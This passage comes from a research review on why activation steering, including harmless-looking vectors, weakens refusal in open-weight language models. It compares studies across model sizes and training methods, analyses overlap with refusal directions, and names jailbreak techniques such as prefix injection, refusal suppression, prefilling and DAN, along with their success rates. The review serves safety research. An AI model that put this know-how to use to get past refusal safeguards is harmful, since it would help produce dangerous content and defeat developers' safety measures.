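| Qwen2.5-32B | 46 of 64 | −29 | −193 | −242 |

Under both jailbreak templates, the slopes get steeper from 7B to 32B, but there is no clear trend on plain requests. A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because the harm also depends on how much the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Under prefix injection, for example, the 32B model had a steeper slope than the 7B model but a slightly smaller average change in ASR. An overlap of 0.10 with a slope of −125 changes the result about as much as an overlap of 0.065 with a slope of −193.

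Vector length is the first of two other possible explanations for the trend. Overlap depends only on the angle between two directions, but the researchers steered with raw vectors. A model with longer vectors is therefore steered more strongly at the same overlap, so its slope would be steeper even if its refusal were no more fragile.

The second is the choice of layer. The researchers steered the 14B model at 63% of its depth, the 7B model at 68%, the 32B model at 72% and the 3B model at 75%. Average damage under prefix injection decreases in the same order, from the 14B model to the 3B model. With only four models this could easily be chance, and the order under refusal suppression is different. But it fits the finding that late layers matter less, and it might help explain why the 3B model looks so robust.

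Li and Kasneci's results support the claim that larger models are more affected only when the models are compared at the same multiplier. A multiplier of 1 raised the average ASR by 17.8 points in Qwen2.5-14B and by 10.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. But in training they treated the larger model as needing half the multiplier, and at 0.5 its ASR rose by only 8.2 points. If that adjustment is roughly right, the gap disappears.

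Results for still larger models are mixed. In the September 2025 version of their study, Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the bomb request, then tested the combined vector on the other 99 requests. It produced harmful answers 50.4% of the time in Llama3-70B, about twice the rate for ordinary random vectors, and 63.4% of the time in the much smaller Falcon3-7B. It worked less well in Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers had chosen strengths that maximized compliance, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary steering.

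In the Big Five study, steering barely affected two 27B models. This is evidence against the claim that larger models are more sensitive, although the steering may have been too weak to change them. The claim remains unproven, but models as large as 70B have lost refusals under steering, so size doesn't reliably protect a model.

### How safety training changes the result

A model's response to steering could also depend on how its developers taught it to refuse. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate good answers. The second is supervised fine-tuning with added written reasoning about whether each request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

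The training methods produced very different levels of safety before any steering. In Gemma, jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 38.6% with added reasoning and 3.4% after ORPO. The method does not explain all of the difference, because ORPO needs paired answers and so used a different set of training prompts.

No method made models consistently easier or harder to steer. When the researchers steered towards refusal at the recognition layers, the jailbreak success rate fell by these amounts:

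| Training method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.0 points | 27.2 points |
| With added reasoning | 18.8 points | 1.6 points |
| ORPO | 0.4 points | 8.8 points |

Training with reasoning made Gemma the most responsive and Qwen the least. ORPO had little room to improve Gemma, because jailbreaks already succeeded only about 3% of the time on it.

The researchers steered two models away from refusal to reduce needless refusals, which is closer to the problem of accidental damage. In Gemma after ORPO, the false refusal rate fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, and jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, or two more answers out of 250. In Qwen after supervised fine-tuning, false refusals fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but jailbreak success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. ORPO may make refusal sturdier, but these two tests can't show this because they differ in both the model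 and the training method.

Steering harmed Llama much more than the other models. At half the maximum strength used in the others, its MMLU score fell from 35.5% to zero in the version trained with supervised fine-tuning and from 28.5% to zero in the version trained with ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that safety and general knowledge overlap inside Llama, but part of the reason could be how they scale the steering vector. They divide the refusal direction by the average activation length and don't scale it back up before adding it, so the same setting steers a model with shorter activations more strongly.

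All of these tests steer along the refusal direction itself. Nobody seems to have trained one base model to refuse by several methods and then steered each version with a vector for something harmless, such as JSON output or Portuguese. That experiment would show whether developers can train models to keep refusing when steering is meant to change something else.

### Reasoning models, mixtures of experts and newer releases

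Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2024 and answer immediately. Many newer models write out a chain of thought first, which might give them a second chance to refuse. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain of thought disrupts simple steering of refusal. The researchers extracted refusal directions at the end of the instruction and at the end of the reasoning, and added them at all token positions.

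This is encouraging, but it concerns vectors meant to control refusal, and other results show that reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model. In the Big Five study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reasoned before answering but still became much less safe under one steered persona.

There is even less evidence on mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks and sends each token to only a few of them. This routing depends on the residual stream, so a steering vector could change which networks process a token as well as what they receive. Xiong and colleagues seem to have run the only test of a utility vector on such a model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons before it answers. In that test, the compliance vector mainly made jailbreaks more effective.

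Nguyen and colleagues left out mixture-of-experts models because it would be hard to trace an effect to one component. They also left out Gemma 4, whose small versions feed extra token information into every layer. These are good reasons to avoid such models when mapping how refusal works, but researchers could still add a vector to them and count the harmful answers.

Among open-weight models from 2026, researchers have tested Qwen3.5 with personality vectors and with vectors from harmful fine-tuning. The study of Qwen3.6-27B steered the model towards honesty and compassion, but its tests of different steering strengths measured changes in the activations and the text, not compliance with harmful requests. There seem to be no published tests of how harmless vectors affect refusal in Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 or any large mixture-of-experts model.

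## Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the loss?

Overlap with the refusal direction explains only part of the loss of refusal. When a steering vector points partly against the refusal direction, adding it weakens refusal, as in the earlier toy example with a refusal direction of (0, 1, 0) and a steering vector of (0, −0.6, 0.8). For trait vectors, this overlap predicts very well which ones do damage. But removing the overlap usually removes only about a fifth of the damage, and random directions and SAE features can break refusal with almost no overlap.

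### Predicting the damage from trait vectors

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

cos(v, r̂) = (v · r̂) / (length of v)

The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the toy example it is −0.6.

Li and colleagues calculated this cosine for the nine trait vectors in their audit, in each of six models. It was negative for the sycophancy and self-awareness vectors, which generally weakened refusal, and positive for the vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and coordinating with other AIs, which strengthened it. So the sign of the cosine matches the effect on refusal even for traits whose effect can't be guessed from their names.

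To test the relationship more formally, they summarized each vector's effect on the attack success rate (ASR) as a slope:

slope(v) = [ASR(1.5) − ASR(−1.5)] / 3

The numbers in parentheses are the highest and lowest steering multipliers. If the ASR is 10% at −1.5 and 40% at 1.5, the slope is 10 percentage points per unit of the multiplier. They then fitted a straight line for each model:

slope(v) = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r̂) + ε

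If overlap matters, γ₁ should be negative, because a vector that points towards refusal should lower the ASR. The fit's R² is the share of the variation between vectors that the line explains.

In the main text, Li and colleagues report this regression only for prefix injection, which they chose because it showed the clearest effect. R² was between 0.85 and 0.91 in five models and 0.02 in Qwen2.5-3B. Picking the clearest case could make the relationship look stronger than it is, but their appendix gives similar results for plain requests and the other template:

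| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The relationship is statistically significant in 17 of the 18 cases. The exception is Qwen2.5-3B under prefix injection, probably because steering changed its ASR by only 1.4 points on average, leaving little to predict.

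Each line is fitted to only nine points, though, so the 95% confidence interval around an R² of 0.87 runs from about 0.5 to 0.97. The fits for the six models also use the same nine traits, so they don't independently test whether the pattern holds for other vectors.

The slope also misses damage that occurs in both directions. If the ASR rose by 20 points at a multiplier of 1.5 and by 20 points at −1.5, the slope would be zero. Overlap can't explain such a case anyway, because reversing a vector flips the sign of its cosine with the refusal direction, so one sign should weaken refusal and the other should strengthen it. Li and Kasneci's trait vectors did damage in both directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which was not in the audit. Something other than a direct push along one refusal direction must have caused that damage.

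### Removing the overlap

A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each vector before steering with it:

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

The activations keep their refusal component, unlike in the experiment of Arditi and colleagues, and only the steering vector loses its own. In the toy example, the vector becomes (0, 0, 0.8), and steering changes the activation from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 2), so the refusal number stays at 4.

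Overlap at the steering layer explains at most part of the loss. If it explained all of it, vectors with the refusal component removed would do no damage. Removing that component shrank the average change in ASR by only 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-14B under refusal suppression, the cosine accounted for 98% of the variation between vectors, but removing the refusal component cut the average change only from 15.6 points to 12.6, or by 19%.

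Li and Kasneci ran a similar test with vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the ASR at a multiplier of 1, averaged over the three traits, plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal component removed | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 45% |
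| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 15% |

The correction worked much better in Qwen2.5-14B than in the other two models. The highest ASR for any combination of trait and attack fell from 59.5% to 35.9% in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 63.5% to 61.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose slightly, from 51.2% to 51.4%.

The share for Qwen2.5-14B is more than twice as high as in the earlier study, and it's not clear why. Both studies steered this model at the same layer, but they used different traits, attacks and judges. Li and colleagues also averaged rises and falls at several strengths, whereas Li and Kasneci looked only at the rise at one strength.

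In both tests, removing the refusal component usually reduces the damage, which supports a causal role for that component. But more than half of the damage remains in every model.

### How a good predictor can be a small cause

The cosine predicts about 90% of the variation between vectors, but removing the overlap prevents only 20% of the damage. Both results can hold if the trait vectors differ from each other mainly along one common axis and the refusal direction captures only a small part of that axis.

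Suppose refusal depends equally on two perpendicular directions, r̂ and s, and every trait vector's component along s is four times its component along r̂. A vector with components of −1 along r̂ and −4 along s lowers refusal by 5 units. Another vector of the same length, with components of 0.5 and 2, raises refusal by 2.5 units. The component along r̂ predicts both effects perfectly because the component along s is always proportional to it. Yet removing the r̂ component from the first vector reduces the loss of refusal only from 5 units to 4, or by 20%.

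Some evidence suggests that steering vectors share such axes. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models with about 50 difference-in-means vectors each and measured how every vector affected 67 behaviors. A single pattern, roughly from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. They didn't test the nine traits from the audit, but if a few patterns also dominate for those traits, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction could predict the damage well even if the overlap doesn't cause most of it.

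Another possibility is that refusal does depend on one direction but researchers have estimated it badly. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, removing it from a vector takes away, on average, a share c² of the vector's true refusal component. For that share to be only 20%, c would have to be about 0.45. An estimate that poor probably couldn't switch refusal on and off in many models, as the estimated direction can, so estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason.

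### Random directions barely overlap with anything

Overlap looks even less promising as an explanation for random steering, because a random vector is usually nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. The squared components of a random unit vector add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/4,096, and a typical component is about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. We can choose the axes so that one runs along the refusal direction, so the vector's cosine with that direction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/64.

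At the strength of 0.75 that Korznikov and colleagues used for this model, the typical push along the refusal direction was therefore

0.75 × 1/64 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2% of the activation's length, and half of the random directions pushed towards refusal. Among 1,000 random directions, the one pointing most strongly against refusal would typically have a cosine of about −0.05, which gives a push of just under 4%. Yet more than a third of the directions broke at least five requests.

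The trait vectors overlap with the refusal direction far more than random directions do, although their cosines with it are also small in absolute terms. In Qwen2.5-14B, γ₁ was −181 under prefix injection. If γ₀ is close to zero, a vector that raises the ASR by 60 points between the two extreme multipliers has a slope of 20, and so a cosine of about −0.11 with the refusal direction. The magnitude of this cosine is about eight times what is typical for a random direction in the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

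A push of 1.2% could still matter for a request that the model only just refuses. But if such pushes explained the damage, nearly all the harmful random directions should have negative cosines with the refusal direction. Also, any vector that makes the model comply with a request it firmly refuses should make it comply with every request it refuses less firmly. Korznikov and colleagues found only a slight tendency toward this second pattern. Mostly, different vectors made the model comply with different requests, which is hard to explain if a single number decides whether the model refuses.

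### The most harmful SAE features

Korznikov and colleagues also checked the overlap directly for the 30 SAE features that broke the most requests. The mean cosine with the refusal direction was 0.027. At a strength of 0.75, a cosine of that size gives a push of 2% of the activation's length. They list seven of the features individually:

| Requests broken | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
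| 35 | 0.005 |
| 29 | −0.022 |
| 29 | −0.015 |
| 27 | 0.001 |
| 26 | 0.017 |
| 25 | 0.024 |
| 25 | −0.006 |

The cosine similarities have mixed signs, and their mean absolute value is 0.013, compared with an expected 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. So these features, some of the most damaging of the 1,000 tested, overlap with the refusal direction only about as much as random directions would.

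The check has some gaps. Korznikov and colleagues report no cosines for features that did little harm, so a weak relationship across all 1,000 features could exist without being visible in the top 30. They also don't say which layer the refusal direction came from. If it wasn't layer 19, where they steered, the cosines would be less informative, because the direction that represents refusal can change between layers. Finally, they describe the direction as one that bypasses safety when added, but adding the direction of Arditi and colleagues induces refusal, so it's unclear whether steering with a feature that has a positive cosine should strengthen or weaken refusal.

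Korznikov and colleagues conclude that steering does not work simply by suppressing an existing refusal direction, and their cosine similarities are decent evidence for this. They suggest that steering interferes with how refusal forms in the early and middle layers, but this is still a hypothesis.

A vector perpendicular to the refusal direction could also weaken refusal. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before processing it. A perpendicular vector at a strength of 0.75 makes the stream 1.25 times as long, so rescaling shrinks everything originally in it, including the refusal component, by 20%. If that component makes up more than about 5% of the activation's length, the rescaling reduces it more than the typical direct push does. This could help explain why random directions and SAE features of the same length do equal damage on average, but it can't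 explain why one feature breaks refusal on 35 requests and another on none. Researchers could test the idea by shrinking each steered activation back to its original length and counting the harmful answers again.

### Similarity across 67 behaviors

If overlap explained side effects in general, two vectors that point in similar directions would have similar effects. Ong and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered towards one behavior at a time, such as thoroughness or empathy, and had another model score the answers for all 67 behaviors. They checked how well the cosine similarity between two behaviors' vectors predicted the effect that steering towards one behavior had on the other. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best of several refined measures explained 23%.

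Part of the reason is that side effects are often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors that significantly affected each other, between 18% and 26% had opposite signs like this. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't correctly predict the sign of both effects in these pairs.

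This problem doesn't apply to the regressions of Li and colleagues, which compare many vectors with one fixed direction and don't test what steering along that direction does to the traits. For refusal, the more relevant result is in the appendix of Ong and colleagues, who correlated each vector's cosine similarity to their refusal vector with its measured effect on refusal. The correlation should be positive, but it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. None of these differs significantly from zero, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals lie between 0.06 and 0.19. Even a correlation of 0.19 would explain less than 4% of the variation.

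Li and colleagues found that the cosine explained 92% of the variation on plain requests in one of the same models, Qwen2.5-7B. The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two studies measured different things. Ong and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 4 to score how strictly the model refused, then averaged the scores over 96 prompts. Only 16 of these prompts were borderline requests, some of them harmless, and the rest covered topics such as coding, emotional support and creative writing. None contained a jailbreak. A vector could therefore make a model much more willing to help with crimes while barely changing this average. Ong and colleagues also derived their refusal vector differently, from pairs of prompts written to bring out or suppress strict refusal rather than from harmful and harmless requests.

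The results of Ong and colleagues therefore don't refute the regressions, but they mean a developer can't conclude that a vector is safe just because it has a low cosine similarity with some refusal vector.

### More than one refusal direction

Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage that remains after they remove the refusal component. One is that refusal depends on several directions, so a vector can be perpendicular to r̂ and still point against the others.

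Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for refusal directions by gradient descent rather than by subtracting one average from another. They adjusted a vector step by step so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it from the activations would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

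They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the b's are perpendicular to each other. The λ's can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. More of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

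If there are several refusal directions, that would explain why removing one of them from a trait vector helps only a little. The directions s and r̂ in the example above could be two sides of a cone of such directions.

The extra directions do much less to support the overlap explanation for random vectors. A random vector's typical overlap with a space of k dimensions is √(k/4,096), which is 0.035 for five dimensions. At a strength of 0.75, going from one dimension to five therefore increases the push along refusal from 1.2% of the activation's length to 2.6%. For a random vector to overlap with refusal as much as a trait vector with a cosine of −0.11, refusal would need to occupy about 50 dimensions, ten times as many as Wollschläger and colleagues found. They can't rule out further refusal regions, but five dimensions are too few for overlap to explain the loss of refusal under random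 steering.

Li and Kasneci used constrained ablation, their method for repairing vectors, to remove one, two, four or eight learned directions from a power-seeking vector, and found the best trade-off with one. This comparison doesn't show how many dimensions refusal has. However many directions the method removes from a fixed vector, the total it subtracts is a single vector, p, and removing only the direction of p would give the same result. One direction can therefore always do as well as eight for any given steering vector, even if refusal has many dimensions.

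Comparing the corrections that different steering vectors need gives a better clue. Li and Kasneci learned a separate harmful direction for each of their three traits, and the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. Unrelated directions would have cosines near zero, so the harmful parts of the vectors are related but not identical. We would expect this if the vectors weaken refusal by acting on different parts of a shared region.

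Wollschläger and colleagues may have underestimated how varied refusal is. They trained all their directions on the same target answers, generated by adding or removing the ordinary refusal direction, and acknowledge that this could hide other mechanisms. The number of directions may also depend on how developers train the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can raise the stable rank of refusal, a measure of how many directions share its variation, and weaken attacks that remove the refusal vector.

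### What later layers do to the vector

Li and colleagues' other explanation is that later layers can recreate the refusal component they removed. The cosine measures the vector's overlap with the refusal direction only at the layer where the developer adds the vector. Each later layer computes its output from the whole residual stream, so a vector with no refusal component at layer 16 may still change how much refusal component the model adds at layer 20.

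Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction directly. In Gemma-2-2B, they found a second refusal direction that was exactly perpendicular to the ordinary one. On 128 harmful instructions, removing either direction from the activations made the other weaker in later layers. Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can therefore still affect each other later in the model.

They then applied a stricter condition, under which removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met it, at least approximately. In Gemma-2-2B, the model answered a larger number of harmful requests as more of these directions were removed together, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the ordinary refusal direction. So refusal seems to involve several separate mechanisms, as well as interactions between directions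 that look separate.

Changes in later layers are the easiest way to explain the effect of random vectors, because they require no overlap with the refusal direction at the steering layer. They would also fit the finding that random steering does the most damage in early and middle layers. A forecasting method from Ong and colleagues that accounts for how later layers transform a vector generally predicts side effects better than the plain cosine does. But this explanation is vague. Almost any result could come from complicated changes in later layers, so researchers need to measure those changes.

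### How to tell the explanations apart

So far, overlap seems to cause part of the damage from trait vectors and almost none of the damage from random directions and SAE features. Part of that difference could be due to the models tested. The strong correlations come from Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5, but the near-zero cosines come from Llama-3.1-8B, where removing the refusal component did little to reduce the damage even for trait vectors. A good test would therefore compare all three kinds of vector in the same model.

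For each steering vector and each harmful request, researchers could record the refusal component at every layer after the steering layer. If steering removes refusal by lowering this component in those layers, the component should fall for requests the model answers and hold steady for those it still refuses.

Researchers could run the model without steering but set its refusal component at each later layer to its value from the steered run. If the model now answers the requests it answered when steered, the drop in that component is enough to explain the loss. If it still refuses, they could repeat the swap with all the directions in a refusal cone. If it then answers, that would suggest that the loss involves several refusal directions. If it refuses again, that would suggest that steering disturbs something these directions don't capture. Restoring the refusal component in a steered model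 would be less informative, because adding enough of it makes a model refuse almost anything, regardless of why it complied before.

Another test might need no new steering, because Korznikov and colleagues have already counted how many requests Llama-3.1-8B stops refusing when steered along each of 1,000 random directions. One could calculate the cosine similarity between each direction and the refusal direction at the same layer, then check whether directions that point slightly against refusal make the model comply with more requests than those that point slightly towards it.

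## How a small shift turns a refusal into an answer

Steering changes a model's activations only modestly, but the outcome is close to all or nothing because the model either refuses a request or answers it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering pushes the request across an internal boundary between refusing and answering, and that this changes the first few words of the response, which the rest then follows. Both parts of this explanation are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is correlational.

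### A threshold for refusal

Suppose the model gives each request a score ⟨w, h⟩, where h is the activation and w is some direction, and refuses when the score is above a threshold. Call the distance above the threshold the margin. Steering changes the score to

⟨w, h + αv⟩ = ⟨w, h⟩ + α⟨w, v⟩

so every request moves by the same amount, α⟨w, v⟩.

Suppose a plain harmful request has a margin of 5, and wrapping it in a jailbreak lowers the margin to 1. The model refuses both. A vector that subtracts 2 leaves margins of 3 and −1, so the model still refuses the plain request but answers the jailbroken one. A developer who tests the vector only on plain requests will see no change in refusals. This fits the audit by Li and colleagues, in which trait vectors usually had a modest effect on plain requests, but some had a much larger effect under jailbreak templates.

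The number of new harmful answers depends on how many refused requests have margins below 2. If 3 in 100 plain requests do, the vector adds 3 harmful answers. If a weak jailbreak brings 40 requests into that range, the same vector adds 40. If a strong jailbreak already gets 80 requests answered, the vector can add at most 20. Steering should therefore add the most harmful answers when combined with jailbreaks of moderate strength. It should also make automated attacks faster, because they have to lower the margin by only 3 instead of 5.

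The JSON vector differs slightly because its strength depends on the current activation. It shifts the score by (z̄ − ⟨h, u⟩)⟨w, u⟩, so the score barely changes when the prompt already includes a request for JSON and changes more when the prompt doesn't mention JSON.

The threshold model is too simple in some ways. A single w can't explain why different random vectors make the language model answer different requests that it would otherwise refuse. The threshold model also doesn't account for how later layers can change the size of the shift.

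Even without steering, the same jailbreak can work better on one model than on another. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and measured how often each prompt avoided a refusal. These rates correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, but only at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. The gap grew when the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each harmful request. So the margin depends on how the template and request combine, and a developer can't assume that a margin measured on one model holds for another.

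*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to testing the threshold directly. Kwon studied prefilling, an attack that forces the model to begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is". Under a weakened version of the attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 harmful prompts and answered 29. Kwon used a classifier on the model's activations to score how harmful each prompt appeared. Depending on the layer, a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one 63% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The margin seems to matter, but the score is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse any single request.

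### Where harmful prompts lie on a plot

Xiong and colleagues looked for the boundary in Llama-3-8B with t-SNE, a method that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. They plotted activations from layer 30 of 32 and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. After steering, 60.8% of the harmful prompts fell on the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector.

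These percentages are weak evidence for the threshold model. t-SNE doesn't preserve distances or directions, so a straight line on the plot doesn't correspond to any single w inside the model, and Xiong and colleagues call the line illustrative. The percentages are also almost equal for the two vectors, even though the compliance vector added about twice as many harmful answers to plain requests as the JSON vector did. Without a random vector of the same size for comparison, it's unclear whether any vector that large would have moved the points as far.

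A linear classifier in the full activation space would be a better tool, because it has an actual w. Xiong and colleagues trained such classifiers, which accurately separated harmful from harmless prompts across the layers. But the two groups were already clearly separated at the embedding stage, before any attention block had combined the words, so part of the separation must come from vocabulary. A classifier that detects words like "bomb" doesn't necessarily measure what makes the model refuse.

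Goyal and Daumé applied principal component analysis to the layer 20 activations of Qwen2.5-7B and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. This fits the toy example, in which the jailbreak removes most of the margin before steering begins.

However, the plot shows only two of the model's 3,584 dimensions, so overlapping points can be far apart in a dimension it omits. The directions with the most variation also may not be the ones that control refusal. Jailbreak prompts are often long and full of stories or role-play, which may account for much of what the plot shows. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied the same method to Llama-2-7B and got the opposite result, with successful jailbreaks entirely inside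 the harmful region at layer 15.

Two studies give somewhat better support. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so the mere presence of jailbreak text is less likely to explain the result. The activations for successful jailbreaks had moved further toward those for harmless prompts, although this was again on a two-dimensional plot. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) did not rely on a plot and measured the cosine similarity between the activation and a harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity at the end of the instruction in most of the models.

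### Representing harm and preparing to refuse

A harmful prompt's activations could end up near those of harmless prompts because the model no longer represents the prompt as harmful, or because the model is about to answer it anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. They explain in a forum post that activations at the last token of the instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the end of the formatting tokens that follow group by whether the model will refuse.

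Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | High | Low |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | Low | Low |

The PAIR result is hard to explain with a threshold on refusal alone, because the model answered even though its refusal signal was high. A better explanation might need two scores, and a steering vector could lower either one.

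These measurements come from layer 27, where the two directions are nearly perpendicular. They are most similar around layer 12, so a vector added near the middle of this model probably affects both. The overlap also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS.

The t-SNE plot is consistent with both explanations. Layer 30 is close to the output, so a harmful request that the model is about to answer might look like a harmless one there even if the model still represents it as harmful. In that case, the move across the line would result from the lost refusal, not cause it.

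A test from Zhao and colleagues could help show whether steering toward JSON weakens refusal or makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. They add a question to the instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". Researchers could ask the same question about harmful requests while steering toward JSON. If the model replied "Certainly" but still carried out the requests, the vector would be weakening refusal without making the requests look harmless.

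### The importance of the first few words

The second step in the explanation relies on shallow safety alignment, the idea that safety training mainly changes the opening words of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued for it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

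The researchers then took the base version of the model, which has no safety training, and forced it to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. With just "I apologize", the rate was 14.4%. A refusal opening therefore gives the base model most, but not all, of the safety of a safety-trained one. Conversely, when the researchers forced safety-trained models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

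In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) suggest why training would have this effect. Once a refusal has begun, even a base model can predict how it continues. Training therefore has little to correct in the later words, so most of the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

When Kwon forced Qwen2.5-1.5B to begin its answers with "Sure, here is", the model refused only 3% of harmful requests. Kwon then added a harmfulness direction to the activations at different places in the answer. Adding it to the first half of the answer window, which covered the forced words and about seven more tokens, raised the refusal rate to 42%. Adding it to the whole window gave 41%, the second half alone 6%, and the first position alone 9%. So in this small model, whether it refuses depends on a short early stretch of the answer rather than on a single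 word.

Kwon also blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the forced words. This reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% even in the base model, which has no safety training to restore. So the forced opening seems to work mostly because language models continue text the way it began.

How far this applies to other models is less certain. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the evidence as compatible with the shallow alignment hypothesis in selected models and settings. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before answering, and the effect of training was spread across the assessment instead of concentrated in the first few tokens. In models that reason before they answer, the stretch where steering can disrupt refusal may therefore be later or longer.

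### Measuring the effect of steering word by word

Xiong and colleagues tested whether steering changes the opening most. They had another model, Mistral-7B, answer the HarmBench requests and kept the 125 answers that a classifier judged harmful. They then fed these answers to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B one token at a time, with and without steering, and compared the predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

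D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x, and p and q are the probabilities from the original and steered models. Suppose the original model starts with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. If the steered model starts with each 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If the steered probabilities were 88% and 12%, it would be only 0.002.

With both the compliance and JSON vectors, the divergence was highest at the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off. In the published examples, the steered models began with a positive phrase or the start of a JSON structure where the original models had refused. We would expect both results if steering mainly disrupts the start of the response.

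But the peak would probably appear even if the hypothesis were wrong. By the twentieth token, both versions of the model have been given the same 19 tokens of a harmful answer, so their predictions have much less room to differ. Lyu and colleagues found that base models become much more confident about the next token after the first few positions, for both refusals and harmful answers. Steering also produced a smaller early peak on harmless Alpaca answers. Comparing the results with those from a random vector of the same size, or one that leaves refusal intact, would show how much of the peak is related to safety.

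A high divergence also doesn't show which words became more likely. The JSON vector might make the model start with a curly bracket, which would commit it to a format but not to answering, since a refusal can also be valid JSON. Forcing the unsteered model to start with a curly bracket would show whether the bracket alone weakens refusal.

### Disclaimers followed by harmful answers

Korznikov and colleagues found that steered models sometimes began with a disclaimer and then wrote the scam email anyway. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a cautious opening leads to a safe answer.

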